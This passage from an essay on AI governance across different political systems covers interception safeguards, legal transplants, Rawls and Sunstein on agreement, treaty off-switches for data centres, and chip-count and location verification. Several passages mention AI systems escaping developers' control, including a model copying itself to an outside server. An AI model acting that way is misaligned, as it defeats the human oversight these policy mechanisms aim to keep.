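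The IETF avoided the dilemma by leaving the mechanism out of the shared standard, but its refusal did not keep interception off the internet. The equipment maker Cisco later published its own interception architecture, which defines a minimum set of common interfaces and does not address legal requirements. The document includes a note from the IETF's leadership referring readers to RFC 2804. By refusing, the IETF had given up whatever chance it had to require good records in such designs.

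*The Athens Affair* (Prevelakis and Spinellis, 2007) reconstructs a case in Greece that shows how much those records can matter. Around the time of the 2004 Olympics, intruders planted software in Vodafone Greece's telephone exchanges and tapped more than 100 mobile phones, including those of the prime minister and several other ministers. The software switched on lawful interception functions that had arrived in an upgrade from the manufacturer, Ericsson. Vodafone had not bought the companion program through which staff would normally enter warrants. If it had, that program and the interception software would each have kept a log, and comparing the two could have revealed taps without a warrant.

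In Greece, then, the safeguard was an optional purchase, although the mechanism came with the equipment. A standard requiring them to be supplied together might have exposed the taps sooner, but intruders this skilful might have altered both logs.

Good domestic law does not solve the problem either, because requiring the authorities to apply to a court does not stop intruders. In November 2024 the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA announced that hackers affiliated with China had broken into several telecommunications companies and copied, among other things, information that American authorities had requested under court orders.

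### Safeguards that rulers want

The Athens taps also suggest the most promising way out of the dilemma. The victims included the people who ran the country. Any government would want to know if somebody was listening to its ministers, so a record that nobody can secretly alter protects rulers as well as citizens.

Rulers have reasons other than protecting rights to restrain the officials below them. They cannot watch every police station, and local officers may take bribes, settle private scores or hide their mistakes. *Rule by Law* (2008), a collection edited by Tom Ginsburg and Tamir Moustafa, describes authoritarian governments that used courts partly to control their own administrators. A stability-protecting state might accept many safeguards on an AI system for the same reason, up to a point.

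| Safeguard | Why a ruler might want it | Where a ruler might object |
|---|---|---|
| A log of every search that nobody can alter | It exposes officers who sell data or work for rivals | When it covers the ruler's own office |
| Checks on a sample of decisions | They show how often the system is wrong | When the public sees the results |
| Two officials must approve each use | One disloyal official cannot act alone | When one of them is outside the ruler's control |
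| Complaints from people affected | They reveal abuses that local officials hide | When complainants organise or accuse national leaders |
| Review by a judge | It disciplines lower officials and reassures the public | When the judge can overrule the security services |

Secure logs and error checks could do real good. If a facial recognition system names the wrong person, a check that finds the mistake helps both the prisoner and the ruler, who would otherwise leave the real suspect free. A shared architecture could therefore make these safeguards compulsory for everyone, with some hope that both kinds of state would accept them. Step 3 of the dilemma is too pessimistic about such safeguards.

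The objections in the right-hand column are harder to overcome because they concern who receives the information and whether that person can act against the government. Making the safeguard a local setting cannot satisfy both sides. A review does not bind a ruler who may choose the reviewer, and if the ruler may not choose the reviewer, the safeguard is no longer a local setting. Premise 4 is therefore false for outside restraints on those in power, though it may hold for many restraints on their subordinates.

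Safeguards that suit rulers can also harm the people who might have restrained those rulers. Suppose an officer finds that a police database lists peaceful protesters as terrorists and copies the list for a newspaper. The access log that would expose a colleague selling addresses to a criminal gang also records this search. In a country with an independent court and legal protection for whistleblowers, the officer might have a defence. Elsewhere, the government could use the same log to find the officer and leave the list unchanged.

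## Agreeing on a mechanism without agreeing on its purpose

Two governments could both require an unalterable log of police searches, one to protect citizens from prying officers and the other to catch disloyal officers. If they signed a treaty requiring such logs, they might be agreeing on a rule or only on its wording. Something would also have to keep each government complying after its circumstances changed. Even if the agreement were real and lasting, it could be wrong for a rights-protecting state to join.

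### Whether a borrowed rule is the same rule

Comparative lawyers have argued since the 1970s about what happens when one country copies another's law. Alan Watson's *Legal Transplants* (1974) challenged the assumption that law is closely connected with the society it governs. He thought lawyers would rather borrow a rule with some authority behind it than invent one, so very different societies can easily end up with the same rules.

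One example is the French civil code of 1804, which Napoleon's armies imposed on much of Europe, as Graziadei (2006) recounts in *Comparative Law as the Study of Transplants and Receptions*. Poland enacted it without translating it. After Napoleon's defeat, most of these countries kept the code or replaced it with a modified version. Importing countries often left out the articles on marriage and divorce, and states sharing AI controls might similarly leave out whatever divides them most.

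Pierre Legrand denied in *The Impossibility of "Legal Transplants"* (1997) that this is really borrowing. Countries can copy the words of a rule, but he thinks its meaning is part of the rule and "does not survive the journey from one legal culture to another". The French code offers some support. French courts used an unlikely passage in Article 1384 to develop a broad system of strict liability, under which people pay for damage done by things in their custody even if nobody proves fault. Courts in Italy and the Netherlands, which had largely translated the code, did not develop such a system.

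However, Graziadei adds that foreign courts often followed the code's wording more closely than French courts did. If every change of meaning creates a new rule, France itself has had several rules under one article. Watson later accepted that a transplanted rule differs from the original, and insisted only that countries copy rules and concepts without the spirit of the original legal system. So the two partly disagree about what to call a transplant.

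In *Legal Irritants*, Teubner (1998) expects an imported rule to change and to disturb the law around it. His example is an EU directive that required British courts to apply "good faith" to consumer contracts, an idea they had called "unworkable in practice". German judges and professors had spent most of a century building good faith into an elaborate system of duties. Teubner predicted that British judges would work out what it required case by case, in relationships such as landlord and tenant or doctor and patient, and that British law would change considerably but remain different from German law.

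Teubner builds on the work of Otto Kahn-Freund, who thought that some rules are like a carburettor, which a mechanic can move from one engine to another, while others are more like a living organ. Rules that depend on a country's distribution of power are the hardest to move. An off-switch for an AI data centre has parts of both kinds. Cutting the electricity stops the chips in any country, whatever people think the switch is for. The rules on who may order a shutdown and whether the company can challenge it depend on the country's institutions. Legrand's argument does little to weaken the case for a shared circuit, but it gives good reason to doubt that two states with the same written shutdown rule would apply it in the same way.

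Research on AI policy has found similar differences in what shared terms mean. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) maps how official texts from 2023 to 2025 connect terms such as "safety". It finds that the EU treats AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to optimise, and China as part of the infrastructure of society. *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* (Fung and Etienne, 2021) compares European and Chinese ethical principles for AI. Both sets include privacy, but the European principle protects people's data from companies and the state, while the Chinese one leaves the state with full access.

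Fung and Etienne attribute this partly to a Confucian tradition of trust in rulers, and cite surveys in which Chinese citizens report high trust in their government. People may answer such surveys cautiously where criticism is risky. Fung and Etienne also mention that the Japanese, who share much of that tradition, trust their government less than Germans trust theirs. Culture therefore does not fully explain the difference in meaning, which may depend as much on who has the power to enforce an interpretation.

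### Boundary objects

People can cooperate without agreeing on the purpose. *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (Star and Griesemer, 1989) examines the early years of a zoology museum in Berkeley, California. Its director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted evidence about evolution and the environment. He depended on a wealthy patron, university administrators, amateur collectors and hired hands, who all had their own reasons for taking part.

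Star and Griesemer credit the museum's success partly to Grinnell's precise instructions for collecting and describing specimens, and partly to what they call *boundary objects*. These are "plastic enough to adapt to local needs" but robust enough for every group to recognise. One was the map of California. Amateurs and biologists used the same outline of the state, but amateurs filled it in with trails and campsites and biologists with ecological zones.

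A label or an off-switch might work in this way for two governments, but the museum had two advantages they would lack. Grinnell ran it and could insist on his methods. Nobody was going to use the specimens against their collectors, whereas a government might use a shared label to find the person who made a video.

Star (2010) complained in *Ceci n'est pas un objet-frontière !* that people who borrowed the concept of the boundary object focused on flexible interpretation and neglected its other parts, such as the information each group needs for its work. This applies to shared AI labels, because a government that traces rumours needs a record of each file's route, while a government that only warns viewers does not.

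### Agreeing on condition that nobody asks why

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is the best-known agreement of this sort. In 1947 UNESCO asked philosophers and other thinkers from many traditions about the basis of human rights. The French philosopher Jacques Maritain, who wrote the introduction to their replies, told a story about a meeting where someone was astonished that champions of violently opposed ideologies had drawn up a common list of rights. They replied that they agreed "on condition that no one asks us why".

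Maritain thought people could reach the same conclusions about how to act from incompatible beliefs. But he also thought that liberals and communists who might write identical lists of rights would rank those rights differently and use one to restrict another. In December 1948 the UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights by 48 votes to none. Eight states abstained, including the Soviet Union, Saudi Arabia and South Africa.

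The Declaration was not binding. When governments turned it into binding law, they divided the rights between two covenants, one for civil and political rights and one for economic, social and cultural rights. The United States has ratified only the first and China only the second, so each government in effect bound itself to the rights it ranked higher. The reasons omitted from the Declaration began to matter only when governments had to accept binding obligations.

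### What would keep a shared off-switch in place

Suppose two states agree that every large AI data centre must have a switch that stops all computation within ten minutes, and that each state's inspectors may test the other's switches. The rights-protecting state agrees because it believes people should never be subject to a system that nobody can control, and the stability-protecting state agrees because it fears what such a system could do to public order. Some years later, one state gains a long lead in AI and no longer needs the other's goodwill. Whether it keeps its switches depends on the kind of agreement it made.

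In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the American philosopher John Rawls describes a *modus vivendi* as a truce that each side keeps because breaking it would not be in its interest. Catholics and Protestants in sixteenth-century Europe sometimes tolerated one another on these terms, although both believed that a ruler should suppress heresy. Either side would have stopped tolerating the other if it had become strong enough.

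A calculation with invented numbers shows why such a truce is fragile. Keeping the off-switch agreement is worth 3 to a state each year. If the state breaks it, it gains *g* that year and only 1 in each later year, because the other state retaliates. Each year of delay multiplies the value of a gain by 0.8. Keeping the agreement is then worth 3/(1 − 0.8) = 15, and breaking it is worth *g* + 0.8/(1 − 0.8) = *g* + 4. The state keeps the agreement as long as *g* is below 11. A lead in AI that raised *g* to 15 would end the agreement, even if the state had been sincere when it signed. Inspections and penalties can raise the limit, but only while the other state is strong enough to insist on them.

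Rawls hoped for something firmer, which he called an *overlapping consensus*. People with different religions and philosophies support the same principles of justice, each for moral reasons drawn from their own beliefs. They keep supporting those principles even if their own group becomes dominant, because their reasons don't depend on the group being weak. In the example, a state that regarded uncontrollable AI as wrong in itself would keep its switches after taking the lead. If it counted breaking the agreement as a loss of 10 for that reason alone, the limit on *g* would rise from 11 to 21. Rawls would probably dislike assigning a number to a moral reason, but the calculation shows what such a reason adds to fear of retaliation.

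Rawls's consensus is about how a democratic society should treat free and equal citizens, so states with opposed political systems could not share all of it. They might share a small part about runaway machines, but that would not settle whether a government may also use the switch on a news service it dislikes.

In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), Rawls argues that liberal societies should accept some non-liberal societies, which he calls *decent*, as equals. A decent society is not aggressive, and it protects certain basic human rights, including life, freedom from slavery and some liberty of conscience. Its law follows a sincere idea of the common good. It need not hold elections, but it must consult the groups that make it up, allow dissent and answer objections. Rawls's only detailed example is an imaginary Muslim country, Kazanistan.

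Two such societies would keep the off-switch agreement partly because both regard keeping treaties as a duty. Mutual respect would also help, because a government has less reason to suspect inspectors of spying if its partner accepts its right to exist than if it expects the partner to try to overthrow it. But valuing order does not by itself make a stability-protecting state decent. If it imprisons people for raising objections, it fails Rawls's test, and a liberal state could have only a truce with it.

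Liberal critics of Rawls think he asks too little, since a person in a decent society may still lack equal political rights. Governments would object on more practical grounds, because someone must decide which of them are decent. Existing AI institutions mostly avoid this test. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) finds that Western-led bodies such as the G7's Hiroshima Process select members by shared values, while China's proposed organisation would be open to any sovereign state. Rawls's standard would admit some states that the Western-led bodies exclude, but not every sovereign state.

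Rawls looks for general principles shared by people who disagree about particular cases. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, the American legal scholar Sunstein (1994) is more interested in the reverse, where people agree about a case but disagree about principles. He calls such agreements *incompletely theorized*. For example, people can accept a speed limit of 60 miles an hour, and agree that a particular driver broke it, without having any theory of punishment.

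His best example is the US Sentencing Commission. Some people wanted its seven members to rank crimes by how much punishment each deserved, and others wanted them to set whatever sentences would deter crime. The members could not agree on a ranking, and nobody had the evidence to calculate deterrence, so they based their guidelines mainly on the average sentences judges had given in the past. Two states could similarly adopt the stopping times that data centres already achieve as their first standard.

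Sunstein also describes agreements in which people share a mid-level principle but disagree about both its foundation and its application. The Universal Declaration is one example, and a treaty that said only that AI must remain under human control would be another. The ten-minute limit is more like the speed limit, because a test can show whether a data centre meets it, which leaves the two states less to argue about later.

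Sunstein argues that such agreements last because the losing side gives up less. A judge who decides a case on narrow grounds leaves the loser's deepest convictions alone, and the loser may win next time. Respect for precedent also discourages people from reopening old questions. Similarly, a state that has gained the upper hand might keep the ten-minute limit because it has become routine and keeping it concedes nothing about political philosophy. But Sunstein is writing about legal systems whose courts can make the loser obey. The two states have no such court, and routine alone is unlikely to stop a state from breaking the limit if it would gain enough by doing so.

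All four agreements could have the same text, and the signatories might not know which kind they had made. Their conduct would be better evidence than the text. A state that also installs switches in secret facilities, where no inspector will test them, probably has its own reasons for wanting them. One that objects to every inspection is more likely to be keeping a truce. An agreement can also change from one kind to another. Rawls thought that people who first accept toleration as a truce may come to value it, as many European believers eventually did after a long time and much bloodshed.

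### Complicity in repression

One objection to a shared architecture is that it can make a rights-protecting state partly to blame for another government's abuses. For example, the state might help write a labelling standard, and another government might use the labels to find and imprison a satirist. A defender may reply that the other government would have built a tracing system anyway. This is sometimes true, and when it is, cooperation causes less harm. But the first state still helped, and it is not cleared of blame just because the other government could have managed without it.

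How much blame the state deserves depends on what it contributed, what it could have foreseen and what it gained in return. It is becoming harder for the state to claim ignorance, because Carter and Carter found that repression increased in autocracies after they received Huawei equipment. The state contributes most if it supplies equipment or staff that the other government could not easily replace, and less if it only agrees on a file format. A switch that stops a dangerous AI system may protect the satirist along with everyone else. The complicity objection is therefore strong against labels that identify people but fairly weak against devices that only stop machines.

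Agreement may also make a repressive government's conduct look respectable. The government could defend the arrest by saying that it was applying an international standard. A defender of the agreement can use Sunstein's argument to reply that a narrow agreement on labels endorses nobody's reasons for using them. But Sunstein does not think people should always keep quiet about their deeper disagreements, and he would allow them to challenge a commitment that rejects "the basic dignity of all human beings". A rights-protecting state could therefore sign the standard and publicly condemn the arrest. If the agreement required silence, the state would have to give up public criticism of such abuses, which is much more than setting aside a theory.

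### Whether rights are a local preference

An architecture that lets each government turn protections for privacy or free speech on and off seems to treat rights as a local preference. People who believe in human rights usually think everyone has them, including people whose governments disagree. They may therefore reject the architecture even if their own country's settings protect those rights well.

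*Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, by the legal scholars Yiyang Mei and Michael Broyde, argues against the assumption that European values are universal. Liberty, for instance, has meant different things in different political crises. The fourteenth-century jurist Bartolus used the word for the right of Italian cities to keep their own laws. Machiavelli later used it for collective self-rule, and English republicans used it for a people's right to make laws through representative assemblies. Mei and Broyde conclude that exporting the concept as a neutral design principle separates it from the history that gave it meaning.

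Their other argument is about power. European jurists once used supposedly universal standards to justify conquest. Francisco de Vitoria thought Spain could lawfully make war on indigenous Americans who obstructed Christian preaching or free trade, and James Lorimer ranked peoples by race and level of civilisation. Mei and Broyde suspect that AI law may be repeating this pattern in a milder form. Like the EU's AI Act, Brazil's AI bill, which its Senate approved in December 2024, puts the human person at its centre, and they wonder how much of the bill is distinctly Brazilian.

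This history is a good reason for powerful states to listen before they export their laws, but it does not establish that rights are merely European. An idea that begins in one place can be true or useful elsewhere, and people outside Europe have often used the language of rights against European rulers. Brazil's constitution has named human dignity as a founding principle since 1988, so the bill may be less foreign than it looks.

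Mei and Broyde also oppose letting each government supply its own values. They argue that the people subject to an AI system must authorise it through their representatives, and that individuals may resist a system that imposes orthodoxy or intrudes on conscience. They draw these principles from early modern Protestant thought and apply them to American law. A state that used AI to enforce an official ideology would violate these principles, probably more seriously than the EU does. If rights depend on what a people has authorised, a government cannot reject those rights on the people's behalf without asking them.

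Kazeev and Phan (2026) start from the opposite position in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, objecting to adapting AI to whatever values a society has. They cite a UNICEF estimate that about 80% of children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month. In some places, an AI that reflected local opinion would recommend hitting children. Rich countries have similar problems, since 68% of Europeans agree that bribery or connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services.

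Kazeev and Phan want every AI system to be competent while staying accurate, honest and lawful. Beyond these shared requirements, developers could adapt language, manners and advice on real trade-offs, such as economic growth against conservation. They would let a model obey a law that requires it to omit information, and they count Europe's "right to be forgotten" as such a law. The developer should interpret the law narrowly and disclose its effect. If a law requires the model to state a falsehood, no answer that obeys it would meet their standard. On this view, a shared architecture could include a setting for disclosed omissions but not one for false statements like the Chinese model's description of Liu Xiaobo.

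An obvious objection is that these standards are also a product of Western history. Kazeev and Phan admit that their defence belongs to a tradition, but argue that each standard can be checked against something other than public opinion. For example, accuracy can be checked against the facts, and honesty by comparing the model's statements with its own estimates of what is true. This works well for accuracy but less well for lawfulness, by which they mean that officials apply rules predictably and impartially. A censor could meet that standard by enforcing a ban on criticising the government consistently against everyone.

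So the floor contains no right to speak. Kazeev and Phan also expect it to stop models from endorsing practices such as domestic violence and caste segregation, but a model can give accurate, honest and lawful advice without condemning them. Kazeev and Phan themselves count more than 130 jurisdictions where hitting one's children is legal. They could reply that competent advice would include the damage it does to children, but then the objection to hitting them would depend on outcomes, and some wrongs are wrong whatever their measured outcomes. A stability-protecting state might find the floor easier to accept than a rights-protecting state, which would want to add rights to it.

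Neither paper supports leaving values entirely to governments. Mei and Broyde would ask whether the people had authorised those values, while Kazeev and Phan would reject some values even if a majority held them. A government would need a different argument to defend free choice over every setting, such as the claim that outside interference usually makes things worse. That is sometimes a strong reason not to impose rights by force, but it does not make protecting those rights merely a matter of preference.

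### Whether order is the enemy of rights

Defenders of stability-protecting states may object that the contrast is unfair, because rights depend on order. Thomas Hobbes made the classic case in 1651, in the aftermath of the English civil war. He argued that without a power strong enough to keep the peace, people live in constant fear and can build nothing that lasts. A right to a fair trial, for example, gives little protection in a city run by militias. Liberals accept much of this. *A Roadmap for Governing AI*, a Harvard paper based on a liberal theory of shared power, also treats political stability as a condition of human flourishing.

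The philosopher Henry Shue made this point more carefully in *Basic Rights* (1980). He argued that physical security is a basic right because nobody can fully enjoy any other right if others can assault or kill them for using it. But he thought some liberties were basic for the same reason. People who cannot protest or take part in decisions are secure only as long as their rulers choose to protect them.

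Restricting speech can also damage order by keeping rulers ignorant. The economist Amartya Sen has argued that the Chinese famine of 1958 to 1961, which killed tens of millions of people, was so severe partly because no free press existed to correct the false harvest figures that local officials reported. By his account, at the height of the famine the government believed it had about 100 million tonnes more grain than it did. A defender of stability can accept this and still want firm limits on speech, but would then need some other reliable way for rulers to learn of problems.

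"Order" can also mean either that people are safe from violence and can plan their lives or that the present rulers stay in power, and the two often coincide. A government that shuts down an AI system attacking the electricity grid serves both kinds of order. If it uses the same mechanism to shut down an AI translation service because striking workers rely on it to talk to one another, it may be protecting only its hold on power.

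## What states with different political systems can share in governing AI

A cap on the size of AI training runs restricts only a few companies, while a rule about what people may post restricts the whole population. States that disagree about how to treat citizens should therefore find it easier to agree on the cap. The table orders five kinds of control by how much they affect the relationship between a government and its citizens.

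| Control | Whom it restricts or exposes at home | What states could share | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on very large training runs | A few developers and data centre owners | A ceiling and a way to check it | Each side fears the other will cheat and take the lead |
| Tests for catastrophic misuse or loss of control | The same developers | Test software, some methods, results | Tests for weapons can reveal secrets |
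| Incident reports | Developers and large users | A definition, a form and a deadline | Reports reveal weaknesses, and states disagree about what counts as harm |
| Content rules | Everyone who posts, reads or asks | File formats for labels | The list of forbidden content |
| Surveillance | Everyone the authorities can observe | Technical formats | Who restrains the operator |

### Why sharing gets harder down the list

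The controls at the top guard against events that rights-protecting and stability-protecting states both fear, each for their own reasons. A virus designed with an AI model's help would spread regardless of a country's political system, and an AI system that escaped its developers' control would cause as much trouble for a one-party state as for a parliamentary democracy.

China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced in October 2023, calls for AI to always remain under human control. The essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, published in November 2026 in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, went further. It warned that advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called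 this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay doesn't commit the government to anything, but it makes it harder to argue that Beijing regards loss of control as a Western worry.

The American government objects more to international bodies imposing AI safeguards than to the safeguards themselves. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected every attempt by such bodies to assert central control over AI. At home the administration relies on voluntary commitments. Reuters (2026) reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies, including Nvidia and OpenAI, have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026.

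The United States could still make a narrow agreement with China. In November 2024 the two countries' leaders agreed to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites this agreement alongside an older example. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of its permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. The United States benefited from a lower risk of accidental war, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

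Bucknall and colleagues consider four dangers of working with a rival on AI safety. Cooperation could make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose secrets, or give the rival a chance to do damage, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software. They judge that researching verification and writing common protocols are the least risky kinds of cooperation. They consider shared infrastructure and joint evaluation of models riskier, but do not advise against either. These are reasoned judgements about broad fields of research, and a particular project could easily be safer or more dangerous than its field.

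Their ranking differs from the order of the table. Rivals will hesitate to share a test of whether a model can help make a nerve agent, though it affects hardly any citizens. A common form for reporting incidents is safer to share but affects more people. Political differences matter most where a control affects how a state treats its people, while rivalry matters most where a control has military value, whatever the two political systems are. The United States and China have both problems. Brazil and China are not military rivals, so their problem is mostly political differences.

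Sharing the content of AI tests is riskier than sharing the software that runs them. The international network of AI safety institutes ran a pilot exercise on British and Singaporean testing software, and two rivals could run the same program with their own secret questions. Tests of whether a model makes false statements reveal little about weapons. Techniques for drawing out a model's best performance are more sensitive because they can also improve a rival's products. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" is useful in evaluations and has improved performance on many ordinary tasks. A state that wants a dangerous capability can also use test scores to measure its progress.

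Incident reports raise fewer military problems but more political ones. Public databases of AI incidents rely on news articles, so they miss incidents that companies keep quiet. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that states could agree on what counts as an "AI incident" and who should be told about it. Both kinds of government would want a report if a model copied itself to a server outside its developer's control. But they might disagree about a chatbot that helped workers organise a banned strike, which a stability-protecting government might call an incident and a rights-protecting government might not.

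States faced a similar problem after the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986. Within five months they had concluded a treaty on early notification of nuclear accidents, which covers radioactive releases that may cross a border and affect another country's safety. An AI treaty could likewise cover only incidents that might cause serious harm abroad. This limit would not settle the whole dispute, because false stories also cross borders, and a government that fears rumours could demand reports about them.

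States can share a format for labelling content, but little else in their content rules. ISDP's *Why we should cooperate with China on AI regulation* (2026), an interview with the French researcher Tom Abram, treats content labelling as a promising subject for cooperation between the EU and China. A camera maker would welcome a single file format for labels. But neither government could adopt the other's list of forbidden content without changing what its own citizens may say.

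Surveillance technology is easy to trade but hard to govern jointly. Police forces under different political systems already buy the same cameras, while their governments disagree on who should restrain the police. These governments can always sign a text that leaves the question to each state, as they did in the cybercrime convention, but such a text creates no common restraint.

### How one state could check another

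The political case for sharing is strongest for limits on AI training, but no state would want to be the only one following them while a rival pulled ahead. Each state would need evidence that its rival was complying.

Most proposals begin by counting chips. The largest training runs need tens of thousands of specialised chips, which only a few factories can make. Suppose two states limit each training run to 10^27 arithmetic operations, and a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, or about 3.5 × 10^19 a day. A data centre with 100,000 chips would take about 290 days to reach the limit. A secret data centre with 10,000 chips would take nearly eight years, so inspectors could miss a few thousand chips without much danger.

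That tolerance shrinks as developers learn to get the same performance from fewer operations. If the number needed halves every year, after three years the secret data centre could train an equally capable model in about a year. A treaty would therefore need to either lower its ceiling over time or steadily improve its counting.

Inspectors could visit data centres and compare the serial numbers of the chips there with the manufacturers' sales records. They would find undeclared chips at those sites, but not chips at sites they didn't know about. They might also learn how each data centre is guarded, what other hardware it contains and who its customers are.

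A location check avoids the need for a visit. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. Since nothing travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from a chip no more than 1,500 kilometres away. Network delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer. A reply that fast to a server in Singapore would show that the chip is not in mainland China, without revealing which building it was in or what it was computing. The method fails if a smuggler extracts the key from the chip or the owner leaves the chip disconnected, although a long silence is a reason to investigate.

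When rivals design such tools together, one of them could plant what Bucknall and colleagues call a "verification backdoor", a hidden flaw that would let a state feign compliance. They propose developing the tools in the open and paying people who find flaws. Under the Open Skies Treaty, another of their examples, states let foreign aircraft photograph their territory. To address suspicion, the treaty limited sensors to an agreed resolution and let the observed state inspect the aircraft first or supply its own. A chip-counting device could work the same way if both sides could take it apart and confirm that it reported only a number and a rough location.

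### Why the same inspection costs one state more

Identical inspections could burden two states unequally. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain this with a model in which one state might secretly arm while the other monitors it. Monitoring has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but whatever it reveals about bases, factories or the monitored government's weaknesses also helps the monitoring state if the two go to war.

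A simplified version of their condition shows how much monitoring a deal needs. Let λ be the probability that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ the probability that monitors catch an attempt that has not yet succeeded. The attempt costs *k*. If it works, the cheat is better off by *G* than if the other side had punished it. The reward for complying is worth up to *S*, which comes from the money and risk that both sides save by avoiding an arms race. Leaving out the discount on future gains, the state complies if

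[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ × *G* − *k*.

The left side is the reward a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. With invented values of λ = 0.2, *S* = 10, *G* = 35 and *k* = 1, the right side is 6 and the left side is 2 + 8τ. The deal therefore needs τ to be at least 0.5.

τ also has a ceiling. Above it, the monitoring state would learn so much that it would gain more by exploiting the information than by keeping the deal, and the other state, foreseeing this, refuses to open up that far. If the ceiling is 0.8 for a country with a free press and privately owned data centres, any level from 0.5 to 0.8 will work. In a country whose government conceals much of its economic and military life, the same visit reveals more that outsiders did not already know, so the ceiling might be 0.4. That is below the 0.5 minimum, so no level works, even though the treaty is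 the same and the second government may have no plan to cheat.

Coe and Vaynman draw a similar contrast between an open state, where civilian firms own the sites and newspapers report on public affairs, and a closed one, where the military owns the sites and also protects the regime. A stability-protecting state need not be closed in this sense, but it will be if it treats political secrecy as part of public order. Inspectors in its data centres might learn about corruption or divisions among officials, which foreign enemies or domestic opponents could use.

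The best-known case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, yet it obstructed the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that it feared the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow the regime. The obstruction kept other governments suspicious and contributed to the 2003 invasion. A state may therefore obstruct inspections even when it is complying.

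Open states can also resist inspections. Between the world wars, Britain had a parliament and a free press but resisted inspections because it feared they would expose its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because of Germany. The most successful agreement of the period covered large warships, which each navy could count through ordinary spying. The burden of inspections also changes over time. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on intermediate-range missiles in one round of talks, but later accepted inspections when both thought the visits would be less of a burden.

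A rights-protecting government has a fair reply to complaints that inspection burdens closed states more. A closed state can already read its rival's newspapers, company reports and court records, so it starts with an advantage that inspection only reduces. Even if this makes the burden fair, it will not persuade a government that feels endangered to let inspectors in.

Inspections can also conflict with rights. Most American data centres are private property, and the US Constitution limits searches. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets an inspected state consider its constitutional obligations on property and searches when deciding how much access to give. A stability-protecting state might reasonably see such a clause as a loophole, since an American company's lawyers could use it to delay an inspection, while companies in the stability-protecting state could not resist one.

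AI data centres may be harder to inspect than missile bases because one building can serve a bank, a hospital and an army at once. Better sensors do not necessarily help. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that technology that makes compliance easier to observe can also make espionage more effective. States may also have less reason to show restraint. According to an article in War on the Rocks, some nuclear agreements rested partly on each side's acceptance that neither could escape the other's weapons, but a state that expects the winner of an AI race to keep a lasting monopoly may see no similar reason to hold back.

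### The dispute over locating Nvidia chips

The United States and China are already arguing about one of these tools, chip location verification, though not as part of a treaty. The American company Nvidia designs most of the chips that developers use to train advanced AI. American law restricts which of these chips it may sell to China, and smugglers have tried to evade the restrictions. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require a way to verify where exported chips are.

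The sponsors present this as enforcement of export law, but Chinese regulators treated it as a security concern. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20, a chip the company had made for the Chinese market, contained a backdoor. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia answered that its chips had no backdoors or kill switches.

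The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 would require a mechanism that "enables reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted", and the Commerce Department would choose the method (Rehman, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026). Periodic audits at the buyer's site would count, so the chip would not necessarily have to send a signal. Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, makes the sensible criticism that an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move the evidence. The other options include statements from companies and, at the strictest, a signal from the chip when it comes online, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

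In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. Newsroom America reports that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm his account. But in December 2025 Nvidia had announced a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in.

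Calling a bare location check a "backdoor" overstates what it does, because a chip that signs a random number does not let anybody read its owner's data or stop its work. But China's worry about what could follow is reasonable. Foster intends to introduce a stricter bill that would require a licence to operate advanced chips, and the licence would be checked before a chip could connect. Whoever issued the licences could disable a chip remotely by withholding one, which importing countries have reason to fear.

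The American rule also treats exporters and importers differently. The committee's text applies to chips that leave the United States or move within or between foreign countries, so American data centres would have nothing to report. An American department would also choose the method. A version that rivals could share would be a different architecture, even if it used the same circuit. It would have to cover chips in both countries and send the reports to a body that both controlled, and engineers on each side would need to confirm that no message from outside could stop a chip.

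The bill advanced quickly at the end of 2026 as one of three chip measures Congress considered adding to the annual defence bill. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott gave the last approval supporters needed to attach all three (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Another measure would stop sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. The US government still allows an older model, the H200, into China case by case. On 8 December, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that a senior Republican had released the defence bill's text and that the House could vote within days.

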